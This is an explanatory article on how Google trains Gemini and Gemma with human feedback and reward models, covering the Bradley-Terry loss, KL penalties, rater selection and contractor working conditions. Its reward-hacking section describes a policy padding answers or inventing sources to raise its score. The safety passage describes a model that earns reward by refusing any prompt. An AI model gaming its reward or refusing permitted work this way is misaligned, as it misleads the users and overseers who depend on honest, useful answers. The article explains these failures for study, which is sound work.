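# Human feedback and reward modeling in Google's Gemini and Gemma models

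## How human ratings become a training signal

Gemini and Gemma are families of Google large language models that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Google shapes how they answer partly through human judgement, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare or grade answers, Google trains a second model to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores higher. RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training after a model's initial training on large amounts of general data.

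Google keeps the parameters of the main Gemini models private and offers the models through its own products. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, is available through channels such as the Gemini app, Google AI Studio and a programming interface, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*). The small Nano versions of Gemini 1.0 are an exception, since Google designed them to run on the user's device. Gemma models are smaller, and anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The first two, described in Google's *Gemma* (2024), have 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The more recent Gemma 4 31B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 31B*). Google released each of the first two Gemma models in versions from before and after post-training, so outsiders can compare them. It did not release the reward model, which scored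 answers during post-training.

### From text predictor to assistant

In general training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and notes on the Gregorian calendar. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem an objective mismatch, because training rewards the model for capturing language statistics while the user wants something else. Often nobody can write what the user wants as a formula,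 and the paper's example is a request for something funny.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, written or approved by people or models, and train the model to reproduce those answers. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format, but someone has to produce a good answer for every example, and the training data don't show which other answers would have been worse.

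To produce preference data, raters see a prompt with two or more candidate answers and mark the best one. Google's Gemini Team notes in *Gemini* (2023), the report on Gemini 1.0, that for many capabilities rating candidates is easier than demonstrating an ideal answer. Most people can say which of two poems they prefer, for instance, though few could write either one. The team uses the broader term "feedback data", which also includes ratings of single answers.

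Human raters can't judge every answer a model generates during training, so developers train a reward model to score answers in their place. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. During reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The scores give the policy little information to learn from, because the usual reward model returns only one number for a finished answer, while the first Gemma models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 256,000.

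The best-known published version of this sequence is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in 2022. Lambert says it used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Google describes the same order for Gemini 1.0: prompts, supervised fine-tuning, feedback data for a reward model, then RLHF.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Raters deliver choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The standard bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge will prefer one answer to the other:

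P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

To fit a reward model, developers run this backwards. They know which answer the rater chose, and they adjust the parameters until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

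loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The loss and the correction are both largest when the reward model is confidently wrong. The size of the gradient on the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. If the model scores one response 2 points above the other, the gradient's size is 0.12 when the rater preferred the higher-scored response and 0.88 when the rater preferred the lower-scored one.

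Two consequences of the formula matter for reading Google's documents. First, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. Second, the formula places all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps in score add up, and the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if actual raters would choose differently. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems fair. It treats disagreement as noise around one true score, so it cannot distinguish a question on which every rater wavers from one on which 73% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 27% firmly prefer the other.

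Google has indirectly confirmed that it uses the Bradley-Terry model for Gemini. The Gemini 1.0 report describes reward model training without a formula, but Google reports in *Gemma* that it fitted a reward function to pairs of human preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, "similarly to Gemini".

### Raising the score without drifting too far

The obvious instruction to the policy would be to get the highest score it can. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is most often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, a paper by Google researchers, state the usual objective as follows, for a prompt x and an answer y drawn from the policy π:

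maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between each answer's log probability under the policy and under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes 0.69 nats, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat.

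Keeping the policy close to the reference model is worth this tradeoff for two reasons. First, the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that it can assign wrong values to inputs unlike any in its training data. A policy that stays near the reference model keeps producing the kind of text for which the scores have some basis in that data. Second, the reference model is already capable, and a small divergence preserves most of its ability. According to Lambert, loosely controlled runs can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and strings of special characters.

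The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does. The ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 they grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the policy will hardly ever give the other answer. An answer that the reference model would never produce has zero probability at any β.

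Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without any reinforcement learning. One draws N answers from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the highest. No parameter changes, and the price is N answers' worth of computation for each reply. Since the selected answers follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, best-of-N also has a KL divergence from the reference model, and researchers use it to compare the method with reinforcement learning on one scale. The usual formula is

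log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, that gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For N = 256, it gives about 4.5 nats, so the divergence grows slowly while the amount of computation grows in proportion to N.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. For long answers, where drawing the same text twice is very unlikely, the formula is close to the exact divergence as long as N is not too large. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, by the reward function's own scores, the selected answer can beat an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time. With 16 samples that is 94%, because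 a seventeenth draw has a one-in-seventeen chance of being the best.

### Reward hacking

All of this raises the reward model's score, which only estimates how raters would judge an answer. The policy can also raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

If longer answers often won in the preference data because they covered more of the question, for example, a reward model can fit much of that pattern by rewarding length itself. Suppose two answers are equally useful but one is padded with repetition. Raters might split evenly between them. If the reward model scores the padded answer 2 points higher, it predicts that raters will prefer that answer 88% of the time, and the ideal policy at β = 1 will multiply the odds of padding by 7.4. The KL penalty limits this shift, but it penalizes an equally large shift toward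 better explanations just as much, so a larger β restrains both.

Lambert distinguishes this failure, over-optimisation, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward is the wrong target. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped showing up on the other. This check catches only errors that the two reward models do not share. If the raters behind both halves favoured long answers, both models would reward padding and their scores would rise together.

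Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. Developers can still change the quality of the comparisons, the design of the reward model and how hard the policy optimises against it.

### Where Google describes its practice

Google publishes three kinds of document that are relevant to these choices. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that technical reports resemble academic papers and cover a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark results. Model cards are shorter and give what Google considers essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. Google may revise them after publication.

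European law requires the other kind. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, partly so that holders of copyright and data protection rights can exercise them. Providers fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets a common minimum. The duty applies to new models from 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). Because these summaries cover data, they are more likely to show where training material came from than how a reward model works.

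The main documents appear below in date order. Dates taken from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index refer to the latest update, which can be well after a model's release.

- 2023: *Gemini*, the technical report on Gemini 1.0.
- 2024: *Gemma*, the technical report on the first Gemma models.
- 25 February and 14 August 2025: latest updates of the model cards for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, each of which also has a technical report.
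- 17 June 2025: *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report that also covers the Gemini 2.0 Flash models.
- November 2025: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).
- February 2026: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).
- 2 April 2026: latest update of the Gemma 4 model card.
- 2 July 2026: Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family.
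- July 2026: the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, by Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues (2026).
- 31 July 2026: Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemma 4 family.
- 13 October 2026: latest update of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

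## How Gemini 1.0's preference data were collected

Google describes how it gathered feedback for Gemini 1.0 in a few short paragraphs in section 6.3 of the revised technical report. The original version, published in December 2023, has no chapter on post-training, and its section 6.3 is about evaluations. The revised text discusses Gemini Advanced, a subscription service that Google launched in February 2024.

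The December version covers the subject in a brief passage headed "Instruction Tuning", which includes some facts about the reward model that Google left out of the revised sections on post-training methods and safety. Google doesn't say whether it changed its practice between the two versions or only its description.

### Prompts and example answers

Google first collected prompts, both single-turn and multi-turn. It defines a prompt as the user's latest message plus any earlier exchange with the model. Multi-turn prompts let raters catch failures that they would miss if they saw only one message. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a cookie recipe four messages later, a rater who sees only the last message would find nothing wrong with a recipe that contains almonds.

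Google lists vendors, licensed third-party material and synthetic methods as sources of its prompts. It used these prompts to collect example answers and feedback, and again during reinforcement learning. A kind of request missing from the prompts can therefore be missing from every stage, and the reward model then has to score responses to it using what it learned from comparisons on other tasks.

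The list doesn't include conversations with users, but Google doesn't say the list is complete. In *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, Google executives Manyika and Hsiao explain that users can switch off an activity setting to stop Google from using their future chats to improve its machine-learning technologies. So Google does use some chats for improvement, but it is unclear whether any became prompts for Gemini 1.0's raters.

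Human experts wrote some of the demonstrations, which are the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. Models generated others, and people revised or reviewed some of these. Manyika and Hsiao describe the review as typical, with experts either writing the examples or checking what a model has written. The technical report's wording, "in some cases", allows for more unchecked examples.

### What the raters judged

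Google then sampled several candidate answers to a prompt, and raters both compared the answers and rated them individually. A comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, not whether either is acceptable. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen is safe for a small child and both candidates state a dangerous dose. The rater may prefer the clearer answer, and the Bradley-Terry loss will then raise its score relative to the other one, even though both are wrong. With individual ratings, the rater can also mark each answer as factually incorrect. Google doesn't explain how it combined the two kinds of data during training, and the Bradley-Terry formula on its own can't use ratings of single answers.

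The feedback covered capabilities and criteria including creativity, safety and factuality. Some of it may not have come from people, because for coding Google combined human and synthetic approaches to collect both demonstrations and feedback.

In the December version, Google also says it kept some of these criteria separate by training a multi-headed reward model. Such a model has one shared body and several small output layers, each producing its own score. Google used a weighted sum of the scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

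The weights in such a sum can determine which answer ranks higher. Suppose a thorough answer with an invented citation scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for factuality, while a shorter, accurate answer scores 1 on both. With equal weights, the accurate answer wins 2 to 1. If helpfulness counts three times as much as factuality, the answer with the invented citation wins 5 to 4. Google has not published the weights it used.

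According to the December version, Google tested different proportions of training data on smaller models and found that the results carried over well to larger ones. It also observed that data quality mattered more than quantity, especially for larger models.

### Which comparisons are worth a rater's time

In the revised report, Google adds that it found the usefulness of human feedback depends greatly on which prompts it selected and how it sampled the candidate answers. It gives no figures or examples, but the Bradley-Terry formula shows why this should be so.

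Two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" might be identical except that one mentions "tiny molecules" and the other "small molecules". The reward model gives them nearly equal scores, and the rater chooses between them almost at random. Training on this pair barely changes the reward model, even though the gradient on the score gap is about 0.5, which isn't small. The same parameters produce both scores, so a change that raises one score raises the other by almost as much.

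Suppose one of the answers is a garbled paragraph about reflections from the ocean. If the reward model already scores the good answer 5 points higher, it predicts a 99.3% probability that the rater will choose it. When the rater does, the gradient is only 0.007, so the scores hardly change even though the comparison took the rater as much work as any other.

A better pair might be an accurate answer in technical terms and an equally accurate one built around an analogy. The answers differ a lot but have similar scores. The rater's choice is evidence about which style to reward, and it will also shift the scores of many other explanations.

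Statisticians measure the value of an observation with Fisher information, which is roughly how much the observation should narrow down a model's parameters. Suppose that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its measurable features. One comparison then contributes the following amount of information about the weight of a single feature:

p(1 − p) · d²

Here p is the predicted probability that answer A wins, and d is the difference between the two answers in that feature. With some invented numbers for the three pairs, the formula gives:

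| Pair of answers | Difference in the feature (d) | Predicted preference (p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiny" against "small" | 0.1 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| Good answer against garbled answer | 1 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Technical answer against analogy | 1 | 60% | 0.24 |

One comparison between the technical answer and the analogy is about as informative as 35 comparisons with the garbled answer, or nearly 100 between "tiny" and "small". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) states the general rule that informative comparisons have a large contrast in features and a win probability not too close to 0 or 1.

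Some researchers choose pairs in the opposite way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes maximum difference sampling, which selects the pairs with the largest predicted gaps in reward on the assumption that they give more reliable supervision. This assumption is plausible, since raters seldom make mistakes when the better response is obvious. The information formula can also undervalue a comparison, because p is the reward model's own prediction. When that prediction is confident and wrong, the formula gives the comparison almost no value, even though a rater's verdict would produce a gradient close to 1.

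The choice of prompt limits how useful the sampled answers can be, whatever the sampling method. Nearly every sampled answer to "What is the capital of France?" will be "Paris", so sampling won't produce a useful pair for raters to compare. Open-ended prompts give raters more to choose between, but they help the finished assistant only if they resemble what users ask.

Google doesn't disclose how it sampled candidates for Gemini 1.0. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) later tested how much this choice can matter. They had Gemini Nano generate 100 candidate answers to each prompt and compared several ways of picking two for rating. The usual approach, which they call passive exploration, takes any two distinct samples. Their most successful method, double Thompson sampling, needs a reward model that can produce many plausible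 sets of scores. It draws one set and takes the answer with the highest score, then keeps drawing new sets until a different answer scores highest. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best.

Double Thompson sampling reached high levels of performance with far fewer comparisons than passive exploration. It also beat a method that picked whichever pair had the most uncertain outcome. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because the uncertainty method can use comparisons to refine the score of an answer that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. This complicates the lesson of the table above, because a comparison can be informative about the reward model's parameters but of little help in finding good answers.

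In this experiment, the researchers replaced human raters with a larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on public preference data from Anthropic. They sampled each choice using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. Real raters also get tired and misread things, so the savings with people could be smaller.

### The loop between the policy and the reward model

The last step in section 6.3 is reinforcement learning. Google describes a loop in which reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy to the limits of what the reward model can assess, while Google keeps improving the reward model through evaluation and new data.

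An invented case of reward hacking shows how such a repair could work. Suppose the reward model has learned to favour lists of sources from comparisons in which the sources were usually real. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces more and more lists, and some that include nonexistent sources still score well. The original comparisons contained few such lists because the earlier model seldom wrote them.

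Google can now sample answers from the current policy and show raters an answer with invented sources next to a plain, correct one. The reward model at first scores the answer with invented sources higher, so each time a rater checks the sources and chooses the plain answer, training on that choice corrects the reward model by a large amount. After enough of these comparisons, the reward model scores the plain answer higher, and the next round of reinforcement learning makes the policy less likely to invent sources.

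New comparisons between answers from the old model would have helped much less, since those answers rarely had the flaw. But fixing the flaw also depends on raters noticing it. If they are short of time and a list of sources looks thorough, they will prefer answers with invented sources too, and the loop will reinforce the flaw.

Manyika and Hsiao describe a similar feedback loop for the Gemini app. Evaluators assess the quality of answers, identify areas for improvement and suggest solutions, and Google uses this feedback in post-training. A suggested solution contains more information than a preference, and Google could also turn it into a demonstration, though Manyika and Hsiao don't discuss this in their overview.

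A later experiment gives some idea of what fresh comparisons are worth. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on prompts from an internal repository that Google DeepMind routinely uses for post-training. They compared four procedures:

- In offline RLHF, all candidate answers come from the starting model. The researchers train one reward model on the resulting comparisons and then train the policy.
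- In periodic RLHF, they switch to answers from the newest policy after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons. Each time, they train a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far.
- In online RLHF, they adjust the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration adds an estimate of how uncertain the rewards are to online RLHF, and uses it to choose which answers to compare.

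Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons could match the results of a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

Periodic RLHF looks closest to Google's description of Gemini 1.0, although Google doesn't say how often it collected new data or whether it retrained from scratch. The tenfold saving therefore doesn't measure what Gemini 1.0 missed, because the comparison was with a procedure that has no loop. Fresh comparisons also explain only part of the saving. The winning procedure included the uncertainty estimates and a small constant added to the training signal, without which earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The raters were again simulated, this time by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on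 real human feedback.

Asghari and colleagues add that shorter periods give better results, but training new models for each period becomes computationally burdensome, so a developer might not run the loop very often. Their online procedure avoids this by adjusting the existing models. With human raters, a developer would also have to wait for each batch of judgments before the next adjustment.

### Comparisons for safety

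Everyday prompts seldom test how a model handles a dangerous request, so Google built a separate collection of what it calls harm-inducing queries. It listed about 20 types of harm, among them hate speech, ungrounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. It then produced queries in three ways:

- Policy experts and engineers wrote queries based on failures they had observed in models.
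- Highly capable language models generated queries from policy-based instructions and seed keywords.
- Automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model break its rules, turned up further queries during evaluations.

The December version mentions only the handwritten and model-generated queries. The harm need not be physical. For example, Google tested a request for a credible-looking web page claiming that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard, the assistant Google later renamed Gemini, wrote the page. The newer model called the idea ethically questionable, pointed to scientific sources and offered advice in case the page was satire.

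Google used the harm-inducing queries for both demonstrations and preference data. Models revised some of the demonstrations according to written policies. For the preference data, Google selected queries and answers using its safety policies and "observed loss patterns", which probably means the kinds of query its models had handled badly. It then collected safety-specific preferences and added them to the training mixture for the overall reward model, which also learned from judgements about ordinary quality.

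In the December version, Google calls it critical to balance examples in which the model says "I cannot help with that" with examples in which it gives a helpful answer. If refusals won most of the safety comparisons and seldom appeared anywhere else, a reward model could learn to give any refusal a high score. The policy could then earn a high score on any prompt by refusing it. In the revised report, Google says that a refusal that cites a policy is harmless but doesn't help the user.

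The data also have to contain bad answers so that the reward model can learn which answers to score low. Manyika and Hsiao acknowledge that preference data may include offensive or incorrect material for this purpose.

Google's experience with images supports its broader finding about prompt selection. Safety demonstrations for text-only queries were ineffective against harm-inducing queries that combined text with images, so Google created separate demonstrations for the combined queries. This result comes from supervised fine-tuning, and preferences about text may well transfer just as poorly, but Google has not reported testing this.

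### Checks on translated examples

Google is more specific about how people checked its translated data. The Gemini API models are the versions it offers to developers. To adapt them to other languages, Google experimented with prompt-and-answer pairs that people had written in those languages and with automatic translations of its English demonstrations.

Google filtered out English pairs that would make no sense after translation. Its examples include a request for a poem in iambic pentameter and a request for a word with one E, two As and one U. At least three raters then judged the quality of each translated pair, and Google kept those that a majority rated accurate.

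A majority rule helps when raters make occasional mistakes. If each of three raters is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The gain shrinks if the raters tend to miss the same errors, such as a phrase that is grammatical but that no native speaker would use.

In this check on demonstrations, raters judged whether a translation was accurate rather than choosing between two answers. The figure of three raters therefore doesn't show how many people judged each preference comparison, and Google doesn't give that number. The check also doesn't show that Google collected preferences in languages other than English.

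### What Google left out

Google does not state how many comparisons it collected for Gemini 1.0, either in total or for each criterion. Without a total, nobody outside Google can judge how much of the result came from the amount of feedback and how much from the careful selection that Google emphasises. A breakdown would matter just as much, since a large collection might consist mostly of comparisons about style and include very few about medical facts.

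Google has also not published its instructions to raters. A rater who has to verify every claim will often choose a different answer from one who has two minutes and judges by general impression. Instructions could tell raters to ignore length or to prefer a refusal in certain cases. The reward model would learn any such rule, and outsiders would see only its effect on the finished assistant.

Google doesn't report how often raters agreed with each other either. Their agreement would limit how accurate the reward model could be. Suppose that on every comparison 73% of raters would choose the same answer. Two raters picked at random would then agree 61% of the time, and no reward model could predict a single rater's choice more than 73% of the time. Low agreement might come from careless work or from real differences in taste. A developer can reduce errors from careless work with better instructions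 or more raters per comparison, but more raters won't remove differences in taste.

Google also doesn't disclose the size of the reward model. In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, the reward model started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy. Google doesn't say whether each Gemini 1.0 model, from Nano to the much larger Ultra, had its own reward model or several shared one.

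Two years later, the *Google Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), marked Google's methods of acquiring data as not disclosed. One reason was that Google had introduced its methods with the words "for example", so the reviewers could not tell whether the description was complete.

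## Who the raters are and how they work

Many of the people who rate answers for Google work for contractors such as Appen, Accenture and GlobalLogic. *Gemini* covers their working conditions in a few sentences. Google's agreements require vendors to pay data workers at least the local living wage. Google also considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for some projects that create or evaluate data, but doesn't name them.

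Google gives more detail about people who rate harmful material. Raters who judged answers to adversarial questions about images had specialised training, a daily limit on their time with harmful content, and access to wellbeing resources and advice.

### The guidance behind Google's rules

Google also says it takes steps to ensure that all the data it collects meet Google DeepMind's best practices on data enrichment, which covers labelling and cleaning data and reviewing model outputs. Google DeepMind based these practices on *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, a 2021 white paper by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups.

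Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) give AI developers five rules. Partnership on AI says DeepMind helped develop them and has adopted them across the organisation.

- Pay every worker at least the living wage for their location, including for time spent on instructions and training.
- Run a pilot with representative workers to find out how long the task takes and whether the instructions are clear.
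- Match workers to the task by skill, expertise or background. For complex work, it may help to keep the same people throughout.
- Provide tested instructions, with examples of correct and incorrect work.
- Give workers a way to ask questions, report problems and contest rejected work.

When a vendor pays by the task, the first rule depends on the second. Suppose the living wage is $20 an hour and a comparison takes four minutes, plus one minute to read the instructions. A worker can finish 12 an hour, so the vendor should pay $1.67 for each. If the vendor overlooks the extra minute, it will assume 15 an hour and pay $1.33, and the worker will earn only $16 an hour. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) suggests that clients ask vendors about this, including whether their timed trials count the time spent reading instructions.

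### Rating Bard in 2023

In July 2023, five months before Google released its first Gemini models, the Bloomberg investigation *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) described the work behind Bard. Six people then working on Google contracts spoke to Alba, and Bloomberg obtained some of the written instructions. Thousands of contractors reviewed answers for as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit one. Workers said they judged answers on subjects such as drug doses and state law without specific expertise.

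One Appen worker compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rated them for helpfulness and relevance. A reward model can learn from such comparisons. Accenture workers wrote answers themselves, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare. These answers are closer to the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning.

The instructions asked raters judging helpfulness to look out for inaccurate or misleading content, relying on what they already knew or a quick web search. They didn't need to check facts rigorously. A sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines called this error minor in the context of the question. That is reasonable for one answer about a singer, but a reward model trained on many such ratings would learn to penalize wrong dates only slightly.

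Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It added that the ratings don't directly affect its models' output and that it has many other ways to improve accuracy.

Workers also told Alba that they could communicate with Google only through a comments field on each task, and that they didn't know where their feedback went. This falls well short of the fifth rule above, although a contractor's managers could in principle answer questions on Google's behalf.

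Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work could make Bard a dangerous product. He told Alba that an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. In June, Appen dismissed six workers, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, alleging that Appen had fired them over Stackhouse's letter. All six got their jobs back before the end of the month.

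### GlobalLogic and the super raters

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, has long supplied Google's search engine with what it calls generalist raters. In 2023, it added a group of "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

Some people who worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic had humanities doctorates. In June 2024, half a dozen workers described the job in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot*. Pay averaged about $41,000 a year, according to 11 employees. One worker, a former English teaching assistant, rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity. His questions ranged from cricket to petri dishes for growing black mould.

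Another said her team of four completed 12,000 queries in four days. That is 750 per person per day, or about 38 seconds per query in an eight-hour day. Some queries may have needed only a glance, but nobody could check a medical claim in that time. GlobalLogic didn't respond to the newspaper's interview request.

Many of these workers worked for GlobalLogic through a third company. One went 28 days without pay because, he said, neither company would accept responsibility. A living-wage clause in Google's contract with a vendor offers workers limited protection if the vendor pays them through another company.

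Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a December 2024 TechCrunch report on a rule change for GlobalLogic's raters. Raters had previously been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new rules, they could not skip a prompt because it needed specialised knowledge, and had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

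Google replied that the change needn't make Gemini less accurate, because raters assess style and format as well as content. That is fair for formatting, which a layperson can judge in an answer on cardiology, but it leaves open how a layperson would choose the better of two such answers overall.

Two months later, the Alphabet Workers Union filed an NLRB complaint against GlobalLogic. According to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), the union said the company managed about 1,800 employees who rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages on internal forums and dismissed Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, for raising the subject. GlobalLogic didn't immediately comment. Google said that Hitachi was the employer and responsible for working conditions,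 and that Google audits suppliers against its code of conduct.

The NLRB has rejected similar arguments about other contract staff. Eidelson notes that it found Alphabet, Google's parent company, had enough control over workers on Google Help and YouTube Music to count as their employer. Alphabet was contesting the issue in federal court in February 2025. Google DeepMind's own employees don't face this dispute over who employs them. In May 2026, its British staff asked management to recognise two unions, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, but their campaign was about military uses of AI, not raters' work.

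In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Most worked for GlobalLogic. According to Goreja's (2025) summary of the report in Business Standard, many linked the dismissals to their complaints about pay and conditions, and some feared they had trained the systems that replaced them. Losing so many experienced raters at once goes against the Partnership on AI's advice to consider a stable workforce for complex tasks.

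A broader survey suggests that these complaints are common in the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines survey answers from 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The survey respondents' median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those given estimated completion times said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey wasn't limited to Google's raters, so these percentages don't measure conditions on Gemini, and the union has an interest in the result.

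### Training data or evaluation?

Much of this journalism may describe raters evaluating models rather than producing data to train them. Google told Engadget that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. No public document shows which ratings trained which reward model, so the three-minute deadline for Bard may not have applied to the comparisons used to train Gemini 1.0.

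Google's statement doesn't rule out an effect on training either, since even in RLHF, ratings affect the policy only indirectly. Evaluation can also influence development. In *Gemini*, Google says it guides development with automated evaluators that imitate human preferences. If evaluators consistently overrate polished answers, Google could choose the wrong version of a model even if its training data were sound.

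### How a rushed rating becomes a wrong score

An invented example shows how poor working conditions could affect a reward model if the resulting ratings entered its training data. A user asks about the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that appears in the Bard instructions. Answer A gives the correct dose in one plain sentence, and answer B gives a wrong dose in a neat table. Among raters who look up the dose, 88% prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model.

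Suppose some raters don't have time to look it up. Half of them will choose A if they guess, but perhaps only 27% will if they go by appearance. The reward model is trained only on the recorded choices, so its scores are fitted to the mixture of raters who checked and raters who didn't.

| Raters who don't check | A's lead if they guess | A's lead if they go by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
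| 25% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Raters who guess make random errors, which narrow A's lead, but A stays ahead as long as anyone checks. Going by appearance produces systematic errors that mostly favor B, so B overtakes A once about 62% of raters do this instead of checking.

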